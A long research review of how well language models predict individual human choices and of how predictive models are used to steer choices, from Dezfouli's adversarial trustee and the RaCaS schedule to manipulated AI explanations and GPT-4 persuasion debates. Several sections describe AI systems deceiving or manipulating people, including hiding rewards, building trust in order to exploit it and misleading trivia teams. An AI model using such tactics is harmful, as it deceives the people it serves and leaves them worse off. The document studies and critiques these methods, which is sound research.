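| Information about the person | Random guess | Best of 20 models | Llama 3.3 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
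| Age, gender and race | 20% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| Answers to earlier items | 20% | 43.1% | 37.7% | 33.1% |
| Answers to the other 49 items | 20% | 49.0% | 43.9% | 36.1% |

In the last row, the best model was wrong more often than right, though the task should have been easy. Personality questionnaires include several differently worded questions about each trait, so the other 49 answers included responses to questions much like the missing one. Economic games were no easier to predict. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest average error was 17.7 points when the models predicted a player's next move from the previous rounds, and 24.8 when they predicted a first move from the same person's play in other games.

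Centaur ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals, behind a close relative of the model it was made from. But it ranked second when Huang and colleagues compared the distribution of each model's answers with that of people's answers. The standard deviation of Centaur's answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general models.

These two results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose 40% of people answer 4 to some question, 20% answer 3, 15% each answer 2 and 5, and 10% answer 1. A predictor that knows nothing about the individual does best by always guessing 4, which is right 40% of the time, but in a population simulated this way everyone would answer 4. A simulator that draws answers at random in the true proportions reproduces the population's spread of answers but is right only 25.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.1²).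 A model that varies its answers realistically can therefore have a lower hit rate than one that always gives the most common answer. This may explain part of Centaur's poor ranking, although a model that could tell how individuals differ could do well on both measures.

Critics have long complained that simulated people are too much alike, and results from the general models support them. Ye and colleagues had several of these models play the participants in 15 published experiments. The models usually got the direction of an effect right but greatly exaggerated its size. Researchers usually express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, so even a small difference looks large when the simulated people in each group are nearly identical. On this scale, where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, the three leading models' average errors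 ranged from 1.25 to 3.9. The unmodified Qwen model's average error was only 0.8, which fits the researchers' view that training a model to be a good assistant narrows the range of its answers.

Chiron's average error was 0.22, so the fault can be at least partly corrected. Chiron found fewer of the effects that were statistically significant in the human data (20, compared with 29 to 31 for the other models), but it also produced far fewer false positives.

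A language model's match to a population seems easier to improve than its predictions about individuals. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples from experiments, surveys and research papers. The models' match to the population improved by 46% to 63%, while their predictions about individuals improved by 4% to 12%.

### Does a conversation help?

People increasingly make decisions while chatting with an AI system, and the chat could serve as the personal record used to predict their choices. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with 1,648 people. Each person first talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject such as music or banking. Half answered easy yes-or-no questions, while the others had to compare options described in terms of one another (the third artist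 gives as many shows as the second but earns half as much as the first) and memorise the details.

The chatbot then posed one of six classic problems that tend to produce biased choices. In some, the wording favours one answer, and in others people tend to stick with what they already have. Pilli and Nallur asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to predict each person's choice from the problem alone, then with the person's demographic details added, and finally with the chat transcript as well.

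| Problem | Problem alone | With demographics | With demographics and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rescue plan | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Choice of restaurant | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Road safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Academic job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The chat made a large difference to accuracy in two problems and almost none in the others. The largest gain was for 44 people who chose between a car and public transport after the demanding chat, without a message about the environment. Accuracy for this group was 13.6% from the problem alone, 43.2% with demographics and 86.4% with the chat.

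With the transcript included, GPT-4.1 predicted "car" for all 44 people, so the chat hadn't helped it tell them apart. Since 38 of them did choose the car, the predictions were right 86.4% of the time, the same score as guessing the majority choice for everyone. From the problem alone, the model had predicted public transport for everybody, so the chat only changed a wrong guess about the whole group into a right one. Most of the rise from 28% to 76% in the investment result also needs no insight into individuals, because with two options, reversing every guess of a predictor that is right 28% of the time produces one that is right 72% of the time.

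The version with mediocre accuracy may have come closest to telling people apart. Using demographics alone, GPT-4.1 predicted that 31 of the 44 people would take public transport and 13 would drive, and it was right about 19 of them. Only six people took public transport, so the model must have predicted all six correctly and been right about all 13 drivers. Chance alone would produce this result about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence.

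In a check that should be routine, Pilli and Nallur also replaced everything the participants had typed with random text and reran the predictions. Accuracy hardly changed, because the model was responding to the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was the same for everyone in a given version of the chat.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models predict stereotypes instead of people. Ye and colleagues cite research showing that general models flatten the differences within demographic groups and have trouble working out someone's values from that person's own statements. The random-text check supports this criticism in this one setting. On the personality questionnaire, however, the best accuracy rose from 32.4% with demographics to 49.0% with the person's other answers, so the models must have been using more than group membership. The results may differ because answers about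 one's own character bear directly on the next such answer, while a liking for pop music has little to do with how someone gets to work.

Pilli and Nallur compared the biases of simulated and real participants in 12 cases, one for each combination of problem and chat. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in nine cases, and the newer GPT-5 did so in four. When the models were told to behave like biased humans, GPT-4.1 showed strong biases in nearly every case, including some where real people had none.

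### Scoring a simulated person against the real one

A richer record might predict a person's choices better than small talk does. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys and took part in experiments as that person. To judge the results, they had the interviewees answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. People change their minds, misread questions and answer carelessly, so it seems unfair to expect a simulation to match a person's answers more closely than their own second set does.

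Park and colleagues reported that their simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their own answers after two weeks and the simulation matches 68% of the original ones, the adjusted score is 68/80, or 85%.

The adjustment is sensible, but a high adjusted score can be misleading, partly because many people give the same answers. If 75% of people give the same answer to a question and the typical person repeats their own answer 80% of the time, always guessing the popular answer gets an adjusted score of 94% (75 divided by 80) without any interview. The score should be compared with the scores from guessing the majority answer and from a simulation that has only the person's demographics.

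The other problem is that a person's consistency doesn't set an upper limit on how accurately their answers can be predicted. Suppose someone answers yes to a question with probability q each time, independently. They will repeat their own answer with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% for q = 0.8. Always predicting yes will be right 80% of the time, for an adjusted score of 118%. So a simulation can beat a person's own consistency without any special insight, and a score of 100% doesn't show that it has captured everything predictable. Real changes of opinion between the two dates can also inflate the score, because they make the person less consistent while the simulation only has to match the first set of answers.

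In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a much broader test of "digital twins", language models each prompted with one person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was only about 0.2. The twins' accuracy looked respectable but was no higher than that of simulations based on demographics alone. The detailed record did raise the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another, so it held some information about the individual, though not much.

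This differs from Park's 85% partly because accuracy was measured differently and partly because the questions were different. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family life, which a two-hour interview about someone's life is likely to touch on. The 19 studies covered a wide range of subjects, some of them quite unlike anything in the twins' records.

### Prediction without explanation

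Some psychologists object less to Centaur's accuracy than to the conclusion Binz and colleagues drew from it, that the model is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, because a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, such as how memories fade or how rewards strengthen a habit, that rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a fine-tuned language model could learn to imitate such people if given the data. Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 adjustable numbers for every human choice in its training data. Fine-tuning changed only a small fraction of these numbers, though still more than one for every choice. Fudenberg and Liang's restrictiveness measure addresses this worry about flexible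 theories.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the ascription fallacy. Two systems can produce the same choices by entirely different means, just as aeroplanes and birds both fly but an aeroplane doesn't explain how a bird flies. To illustrate this, they described the spaceship planning game to other language models that hadn't been trained on human choices in it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

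Binz and colleagues have two partial answers. One is that Centaur predicts some kinds of behaviour better than others. In a study where participants had to guess other players' moves in economic games, it predicted human moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. The human participants were also worse at predicting the artificial player. This shows that the finished model is biased towards human behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method could have produced a model of something else.

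An opaque predictor can help people find an explanation for the choices it predicts. The researchers took an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. According to its description, participants counted the good ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. A formula based on this description fitted the data better than the three theories in the original study, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

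The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people were weighing the experts' reliability against the number of good ratings, not using it only to break ties. A one-line formula that averages the two considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Centaur had served as an estimate of the noise ceiling, which showed that the first formula had missed something and where to look. This is one small experiment, but it shows that a model can be useful even if it explains nothing by itself.

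How a model makes its predictions matters even to someone who only wants them to be accurate, because a predictor that has learned surface regularities can fail without warning when the situation changes. Orr and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell how Centaur handles unexpected situations, given how much data it has already learned from. Pilli and Nallur note a particular difficulty with classic experiments, whose problems appear so widely in existing data that a model may have learned the textbook answers along with the questions.

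Tests on new material give the doubters some support. Centaur still predicted well when a task had a third option or a new story, which are fairly small changes, but it did worse than ordinary language models on a personality questionnaire. Chiron kept only about a fifth of its lead on questionnaires it hadn't been trained on. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards people from rich Western countries and leave out every experiment that doesn't work as text. A model trained on the person and the kind of choice in question can predict fairly well, but its score there is a poor guide to how well it will predict a different kind of choice.

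## When does the ability to predict a choice become the ability to change it?

Suppose a café's regular customer has a 90% chance of buying a coffee today, or 91% after seeing an advertisement. An occasional customer has a 30% chance, or 45% after seeing it. The regular is much easier to predict, but the café gains more by advertising to the occasional customer. A hundred advertisements would produce one extra sale on average if sent to regulars, and 15 if sent to occasional customers.

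The advertisement's treatment effect, the difference it makes, is therefore 1 percentage point for the regular customer and 15 for the occasional one. The café could easily miss this in its sales records. If it advertises only to regulars, 91% of the people who see the advertisement will buy a coffee, and the café may conclude that advertising is very effective.

A model can forecast well while capturing very little of the advertisement's effect. Suppose half of the occasional customers see the advertisement. A model that includes its exact effect, and forecasts 45% for those who saw it and 30% for the rest, has a log loss of 0.650. A model that ignores the advertisement and forecasts 37.5% for everybody has a log loss of 0.662, less than 2% higher. Log loss barely distinguishes the two models, though only the first would show the café that the advertisement works.

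### Choosing whom to nudge

To learn a treatment effect, someone usually has to act on some people and not on others. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to students who had to renew their applications for financial aid. They write the effect of a reminder on students with characteristics x as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is 1 if a student would renew on time with a reminder and 0 if not, Y(0) is the same without a reminder, and E is the average over students with those characteristics. Nobody can observe both numbers for one student. But if chance decides who gets a reminder, researchers can compare similar students who did and didn't get one.

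In a study of more than 53,000 community college students in New York, text messages and emails raised the share who renewed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

Athey and colleagues found that a college that could remind only some students would do best to start with those in the middle, who are neither the most nor the least likely to renew, and leave the least likely until last. Starting with the least likely, who seem to need a reminder most, would do very poorly, and even starting with the most likely would work better. In 2017, reminding the best-chosen half of the students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

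A simple model shows why the middle is a good place to start. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing, p/(1 − p), by the same number. Multiplying the odds by 1.31 turns 37% into about 43%, and has these effects on other students:

| Chance of renewing without a reminder | With a reminder | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 24.6% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 56.6% | 6.6 |
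| 80% | 83.9% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 1.1 |

Athey and colleagues built a model of this kind on top of an ordinary forecast of who would renew anyway. It was better at choosing which students to remind than a flexible machine-learning method that estimated each student's treatment effect directly, because the direct estimates were noisy. The forecast was valuable, but it took an experiment to find out which end of its ranking to target. Without one, the college might well have sent its reminders to the wrong end.

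Businesses make the same mistake with customers who are about to leave. Eva Ascarza argued, in a paper that won an award from the American Marketing Association (2019), that firms should aim their offers at the customers most likely to respond instead of those most likely to leave. According to Athey and colleagues, targeting customers by their risk of leaving worked considerably worse in Ascarza's data.

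### Training a machine to steer

Steering someone over many rounds is harder than sending a reminder, because each action changes how the person will respond to the next one. A machine could in principle learn to do this by trial and error on people, but it would need far more practice than people could give it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave the first full demonstration of a way round this problem, which is to let the machine practise on a model of people. Their method has three steps:

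1. They fitted a learner model, a stand-in for real people, to records of people doing a task. It was a small neural network that kept a running summary of what a person had done and seen, and used it to predict the next choice.
2. They froze the learner model and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary earned a point whenever the learner model did what the researchers wanted, and gradually came to favour the actions that earned it most over the whole task.
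3. They let the adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model kept track of each person's real choices, and the adversary used its running summary to decide what to do next.

In one task, people chose between a square on the left and a square on the right 100 times. After each choice, they saw whether they had earned a reward. The adversary assigned rewards to the squares before each choice to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall.

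The learner model was trained on data from 484 earlier players. Another 157 people then played against the adversary on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose the target 70% of the time.

### How to hide a reward

People saw only the result of the square they chose, so the adversary could use up the other square's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. This invented example has eight rounds and five rewards on each square:

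| Round | Reward on target? | Reward on other square? | Person chooses | Person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | target | reward |
| 2 | yes | no | target | reward |
| 3 | no | yes | target | nothing |
| 4 | yes | yes | target | reward |
| 5 | no | no | other | nothing |
| 6 | yes | yes | target | reward |
| 7 | no | yes | target | nothing |
| 8 | yes | yes | target | reward |

The person has found all five of the target's rewards and none of the other square's. As far as they can tell, the target gives a reward five times out of seven and the other square never does.

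Prediction helps the adversary decide when to place rewards. If it puts a reward on the other square when the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target, the person has only a 10% chance of finding it. The predictions don't have to be certain, because the adversary can wait for the rounds in which the learner model's predictions are most confident.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see what tactics the adversary had found. It often began by rewarding the target in every round. Once the simulated player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and began to use up the rewards for the other square. If the player switched, it briefly rewarded the target more often. It also exploited players who tended to alternate. After trying the other square and finding nothing, they usually returned to the target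 in the next round, so the adversary could put a reward on the other square with little risk that they would collect it.

### Inducing mistakes and building trust

Another experiment tested attention. In 350 rounds, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It had practised on a model of how 770 people had responded to the symbols in random order.

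The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. It couldn't leave them all until the end, because people would then have needed to stay alert only for a short stretch. The increase of 2.2 errors is modest, but the adversary caused it without seeing anything the person did, by using an order it had learned that was hard for people in general.

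The last experiment was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and sent some of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

The learner model trained on data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. The random repayments served the same purpose as choosing at random which students to remind, because they showed how people responded to each size of repayment. People generally invested more after generous repayments.

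Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on this learner model, one of them to earn as much as possible for itself. In games against 209 people, this adversary made large repayments at first, even to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee.

The other adversary tried to make the final earnings of both players equal, and 155 people played against it. If an investor sends x units and the trustee returns a share f of the tripled amount, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3xf and the trustee with 3x(1 − f). These are equal when

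f = 2/3 − 10/(3x).

To equalise earnings, the trustee has to return a third of what it receives when the investor sends 10, which leaves both players with 20. When the investor sends 20, the trustee has to return half, which leaves both with 30. If the investor sends less than 5, the trustee can't equalise earnings, because the investor ends up with more than the trustee even if the trustee returns nothing. The adversary therefore repaid generously early on to encourage larger investments, then repaid in proportion to what people sent. The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

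The two adversaries used the same predictions of how people would respond, and differed only in the goal the researchers set for them. Both changed what people did, but only the selfish one built trust in order to exploit it. The goal of such a system is a better indication of whether it is likely to harm people than the accuracy of its predictions.

### When the learner model is wrong

How well an adversary can steer people's choices depends on how closely the model it was trained against matches their behaviour. In the two-option task, the adversary got the learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but people chose it only 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those in the training data.

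Another possible cause is what the researchers call extrapolation error. The learner model was trained on data from people whom nobody was trying to steer, but the adversary puts players in situations that are rare in that data. Training the adversary makes this worse because it rewards whatever works on the model, including tricks that work only because the model predicts people's behavior incorrectly. The researchers tried to limit the problem by using very small networks.

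They also tested what happens when the adversary has learned to steer the wrong kind of player. For this, they used a standard model called Q-learning, in which a player keeps an estimate of the value of each option. After each choice, the estimate V for the chosen option changes to

V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets how fast the player learns. The other option's estimate stays the same. The player then usually chooses the option with the higher estimate.

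Different strategies worked on a Q-learner and on people. In the first half of the game, the adversary gave the target just a few rewards and the other square none, which was enough to keep the Q-learner choosing the target 70–80% of the time. The adversary used up the other square's rewards towards the end. With the learner model of real people, it had to intervene more often, giving a run of rewards at the start and extra ones whenever the model strayed from the target.

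Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the two-option task, found much the same in simulations in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They compared Q-learning with CATIE, a model that combines several human habits, such as following trends and sticking with the last choice. The table shows how often simulated players chose the target when the schedule could adapt to their choices.

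| Simulated player | Schedule designed for | Target chosen | Simulation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Q-learner | 73% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Q-learner | people | 55% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| model of people | people | 76% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| model of people | Q-learner | 58% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Q-learner | Q-learner | 70% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learner | CATIE | 52% | Dan and Loewenstein |

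The mismatched schedules lost most of their effect, since a player who ignored the schedule would choose the target 50% of the time. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a designer with the wrong model did worse than one with no model. Without a model, the designer could put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end, which made the Q-learner choose the target 55% of the time.

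All these tests used simulated players, so they don't show how badly a mismatched schedule would do with people. But they do show that steering is a demanding test of a model, because a model that predicts well in familiar situations may be no help in creating new ones.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein devised the two-option task for a competition between two ways of influencing people. "Choice architects" rely on psychological principles, such as the strong effect of first impressions. "Choice engineers" use a mathematical model to calculate which arrangement should work best. They compare the problem to organising a seminar with a different guest every week, where the organiser knows which speakers are the most interesting and must choose an order that keeps students coming.

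Competitors could enter a fixed schedule, which set all 50 rewards in advance, or an adaptive one, which responded to each person's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, far too many to test on people. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced only one schedule.

The organisers concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or intuition alone.

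Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, who created the highest-scoring adaptive entry, concluded instead that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to see whether it continues. They credit their success to this psychological principle in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). They drew the conclusion from testing early versions on colleagues, who kept making remarks such as "I think I've figured out the logic", as they recall in *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the entry.

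Their algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), begins by rewarding every second choice of the target. From round 12 it rewards every third choice, later every fourth and then every fifth, so that there is always a new pattern to work out. If a person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. The algorithm assigns rewards to the other option on the same rounds as the target, when the person expects a reward from the target and is unlikely to switch. It saves any leftover rewards for the final rounds.

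People who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two nearly identical versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, both higher than every other entry. Their lead over the best fixed schedule was probably between 2 and 8 percentage points.

The two conclusions can both hold because they seem to concern different parts of the competition. RaCaS beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive, so the CATIE schedule can only have been the most effective of the fixed ones. Even among those, its advantage over intuition may have been small. The RaCaS team also entered a fixed schedule based on intuition, which scored about 64%, and they report that it was not significantly worse than the winner. The organisers could still be right that the model beat intuition in general, if most of the other intuitive schedules did worse.

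RaCaS also had the advantage of adapting to each person. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule adapt raised its score from 64% to 70% with no change in the underlying model. That gain is about the same as RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedules, so adaptation alone might account for most of the lead. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is further evidence for this. It also adapted to each person, and it reached 70% on the same task by learning from data alone, without being given the principle that people like patterns. The participants were different, but there is no sign that the principle achieved more than the learned model did.

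It is also unclear how much of RaCaS's success came from the pattern. The algorithm hides rewards while creating regularity, and the competition didn't include a version that hid them equally well without a pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people liked the regularity itself, a feeling of control, or the reduced uncertainty.

Models and psychology are also less distinct than they sound. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev built CATIE from several known human tendencies, much as Erev and colleagues did with BEAST. An engineer who uses CATIE is also relying on psychology, in a form precise enough to calculate with.

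### What steering cost people

Each reward in the competition was worth one cent, on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents. Each option carried a reward in a quarter of the rounds, so a person who tossed a coin or always chose the target would find 25 rewards on average. People who faced RaCaS found about 25.4, which is not significantly different.

People who faced RaCaS could have done better by exploring. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. This difference, worth 3.4 cents, may overstate the cost of being steered, because people who divided their choices more evenly may also have been paying more attention.

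Comparing schedules avoids that problem because people were assigned to them at random. Under the other schedules, people found more than 28 rewards on average, so facing RaCaS cost a person about three cents or more. Most of the other schedules were also designed to steer people, so the loss compared with an unplanned schedule could be different.

People who preferred the target had good reason to, because in their experience it had given rewards more often per choice. RaCaS misled them by controlling which evidence they saw. The effect reinforced itself, because the less often they tried the other option, the easier it became to hide its rewards. This counts as manipulation in the sense used here because it worked by hiding what was being done and left people slightly worse off.

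### Steering people who take advice

A system that gives advice can steer people through the reasons it offers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin trained a model to predict how people respond to an AI system's recommendation and the explanation shown with it. They then used the model to choose explanations that would push people towards particular decisions, without changing the recommendations.

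When Li and Yin used the method to help people, the chosen explanations made decisions more accurate in three of four tasks, but when they used it to do harm, decisions became less fair to particular groups. People rated both kinds of altered explanation about as useful and transparent as ordinary ones, so they gave little sign of having noticed a difference.

The underlying models predicted only 65–79% of people's decisions correctly, and each was trained on data from 80 people or fewer. A model can evidently help steer people's decisions without predicting them especially well, as long as it captures how those decisions change with what people see. Whether a system can also change people's minds through conversation is a separate question.

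### Detecting a steering schedule

People rarely notice that a schedule is steering them, but their choices may reveal it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that looks for signs of steering in records of behaviour. The test fits a neural network with only four internal units to people's choices and rewards, then uses it to work out where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening to them.

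The effect of steering is clearest when a person keeps choosing an option that never gives a reward. Their preference should normally drift away from it, and the network shows where that drift would stop, which is called the fixed point. In the two-option task, the fixed point without steering was −0.24 log-odds, or about a 44% probability of choosing the option, so people slightly disfavoured it. With steering, it was +1.11, or about 75%, so they continued to favour the option despite getting no reward.

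To audit a real system, an investigator would fit the network to its activity logs, calculate each user's fixed point, and look for users outside the normal range. That range is hard to establish. Researchers can record how people behave before anyone tries to steer them, but many users of a commercial app have never used it without an algorithm deciding what they get. An unusual fixed point might also have an innocent cause, since people stay loyal to things they like through a few disappointments.

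George and colleagues could also partly predict, before any steering began, who would be susceptible. The correlation of −0.60 accounts for about a third of the variation between people. The 36% of people they classed as resistant had been close to indifferent at the start. The researchers suggest using this measure to identify users at risk, but a company that wanted to steer people could use it to choose its targets.

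### From squares to ordinary life

The two-option task gives the adversary far more power than anyone normally has over another person's choices. People start with no reason to prefer either square, and they know nothing about the squares except what the schedule shows them. Someone choosing between two supermarkets can look at prices, ask friends and remember years of shopping. Showing people what reward the other square would have given would remove the adversary's main trick, because they would see that both squares offer the same total reward.

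Existing preferences would also weaken the effect. Moving someone from a 50% to a 70% chance of choosing the target multiplies their odds by 2.33. The same multiplier would raise the chance that a shopper buys a certain brand from 5% to about 11%. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether steering multiplies everyone's odds equally, but a 20-point effect in the laboratory could easily be much smaller where people have firm habits.

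People also had little reason to think hard about whether they were missing something, because each reward was worth a cent and the total bonus was about 25 cents. They might explore more if a mistake could cost them a month's rent. The task ended after 100 choices, and the experiments didn't test whether the preference lasted.

Studies outside the laboratory also suggest caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of published research on nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. They argue that the RaCaS result is a lower bound on what such an algorithm could do, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That is reasonable for the task they studied, but the result is weak evidence of what an algorithm could do when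 it controls only part of what people see.

Some interventions work even though the average effect is close to zero. The reminders to students raised on-time renewals by 6 and 12 percentage points, and real money was at stake. But their purpose was open, and they encouraged students to claim money for their own studies. It would probably be harder to get the same students to do something that cost them money.

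Steering is also easier when the steerer quickly learns whether it has worked. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning to Lie* that an AI assistant could use a learned model of people's trust to mislead small teams in a trivia game, but they doubt the method would work where people don't get immediate feedback.

In other respects, a large online company is better placed than the researchers were. It may have years of records on each user, while the adversary had at most 100 choices. It can also retrain its model on people it has already tried to steer, which Dezfouli and colleagues suggest doing to correct a model that fails in new situations. And it can randomly vary what users see and measure the results, as the New York colleges did with their reminders. A company that does this can learn directly which actions change people's choices, even if it is not especially good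 at predicting what each person will do.

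## Does knowing a person make an AI system more persuasive?

A chatbot might persuade someone by arguing well, or by working out which argument will move that particular person. There is now strong evidence that AI systems argue well, but far weaker evidence that they gain much from knowing whom they are arguing with.

### How much targeting can add

Suppose a campaign has two messages in favour of a new tram line. A message about clean air raises support by 4 points among half of the public and by 2 points among the other half. A message about jobs raises it by 2 points in the first half and 4 points in the second. Sending either message to everyone would raise support by 3 points on average. If the campaign knew which message suited each person, it would gain 4 points. If it picked the better message for 60% of people, it would gain 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 points.

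A hit rate of 60% wins 20 coins in a hundred rounds of matching pennies, but here it adds only a fifth of a point, because the wrong message still works half as well as the right one. In general, if the better message moves a person by a and the worse one by b, a campaign with hit rate p gains

(p − ½)(a − b)

more than it would by sending everyone the same message. Targeting therefore adds much only if the predictions are good and people respond very differently to the two messages.

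The formula assumes that each message suits half of the public. Other cases can be better or worse for targeting:

| Effect of better and worse message | Share suited by the more popular message | Same message for all | Targeting, 60% right | Perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +2 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| +4 and +2 | 80% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| +4 and −2 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

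In the second row, targeting does worse than sending everyone the popular message, because the majority guess is correct 80% of the time. In the third row, the wrong message backfires, so knowing the audience can help much more.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, points out that a persuader who can personalise has strictly more options than one who can't, so it is useful to ask how much personalisation adds. This holds for a persuader who knows when to ignore a weak prediction, but one who always follows the prediction can end up in the second row.

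Predicting which message will suit someone is also harder than predicting what they will choose, because the campaign has to compare two treatment effects.

### Debates with and without personal data

The best-known experiment on the question is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 people for short online debates on subjects such as school uniforms. They gave each person a side to argue and matched them with another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, people rated how much they agreed with the proposition from 1 to 5.

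The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. It shows the change in the odds that a person ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

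Only GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than the humans. The 81% includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people in general, though many people have taken it as the benefit of personalisation alone. The effect of personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with and without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

The original article described this difference as statistically significant. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explained that this was a calculation error, and that the comparison can't establish whether personalisation gave GPT-4 an advantage. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cited the 81% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and described a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role.

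The estimate is imprecise because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. If 30% of people would end up on their opponent's side after debating GPT-4 without personal data, the best estimate implies that 39% would after debating GPT-4 with it. The interval runs from 29% to 49%, so personal data could have made a large difference or none.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Measuring a small effect takes far more people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

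They tried three ways of using personal data:

- giving the chatbot the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it
- training the chatbot on earlier conversations together with the ratings, reasons and nine facts about each person, such as age and party
- using the same data to train a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade that person

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversations without personal data moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The sample was large enough to show that this small benefit was real. It was a gain of about 5%, close to the 7% gain from 60% accurate targeting in the tram example.

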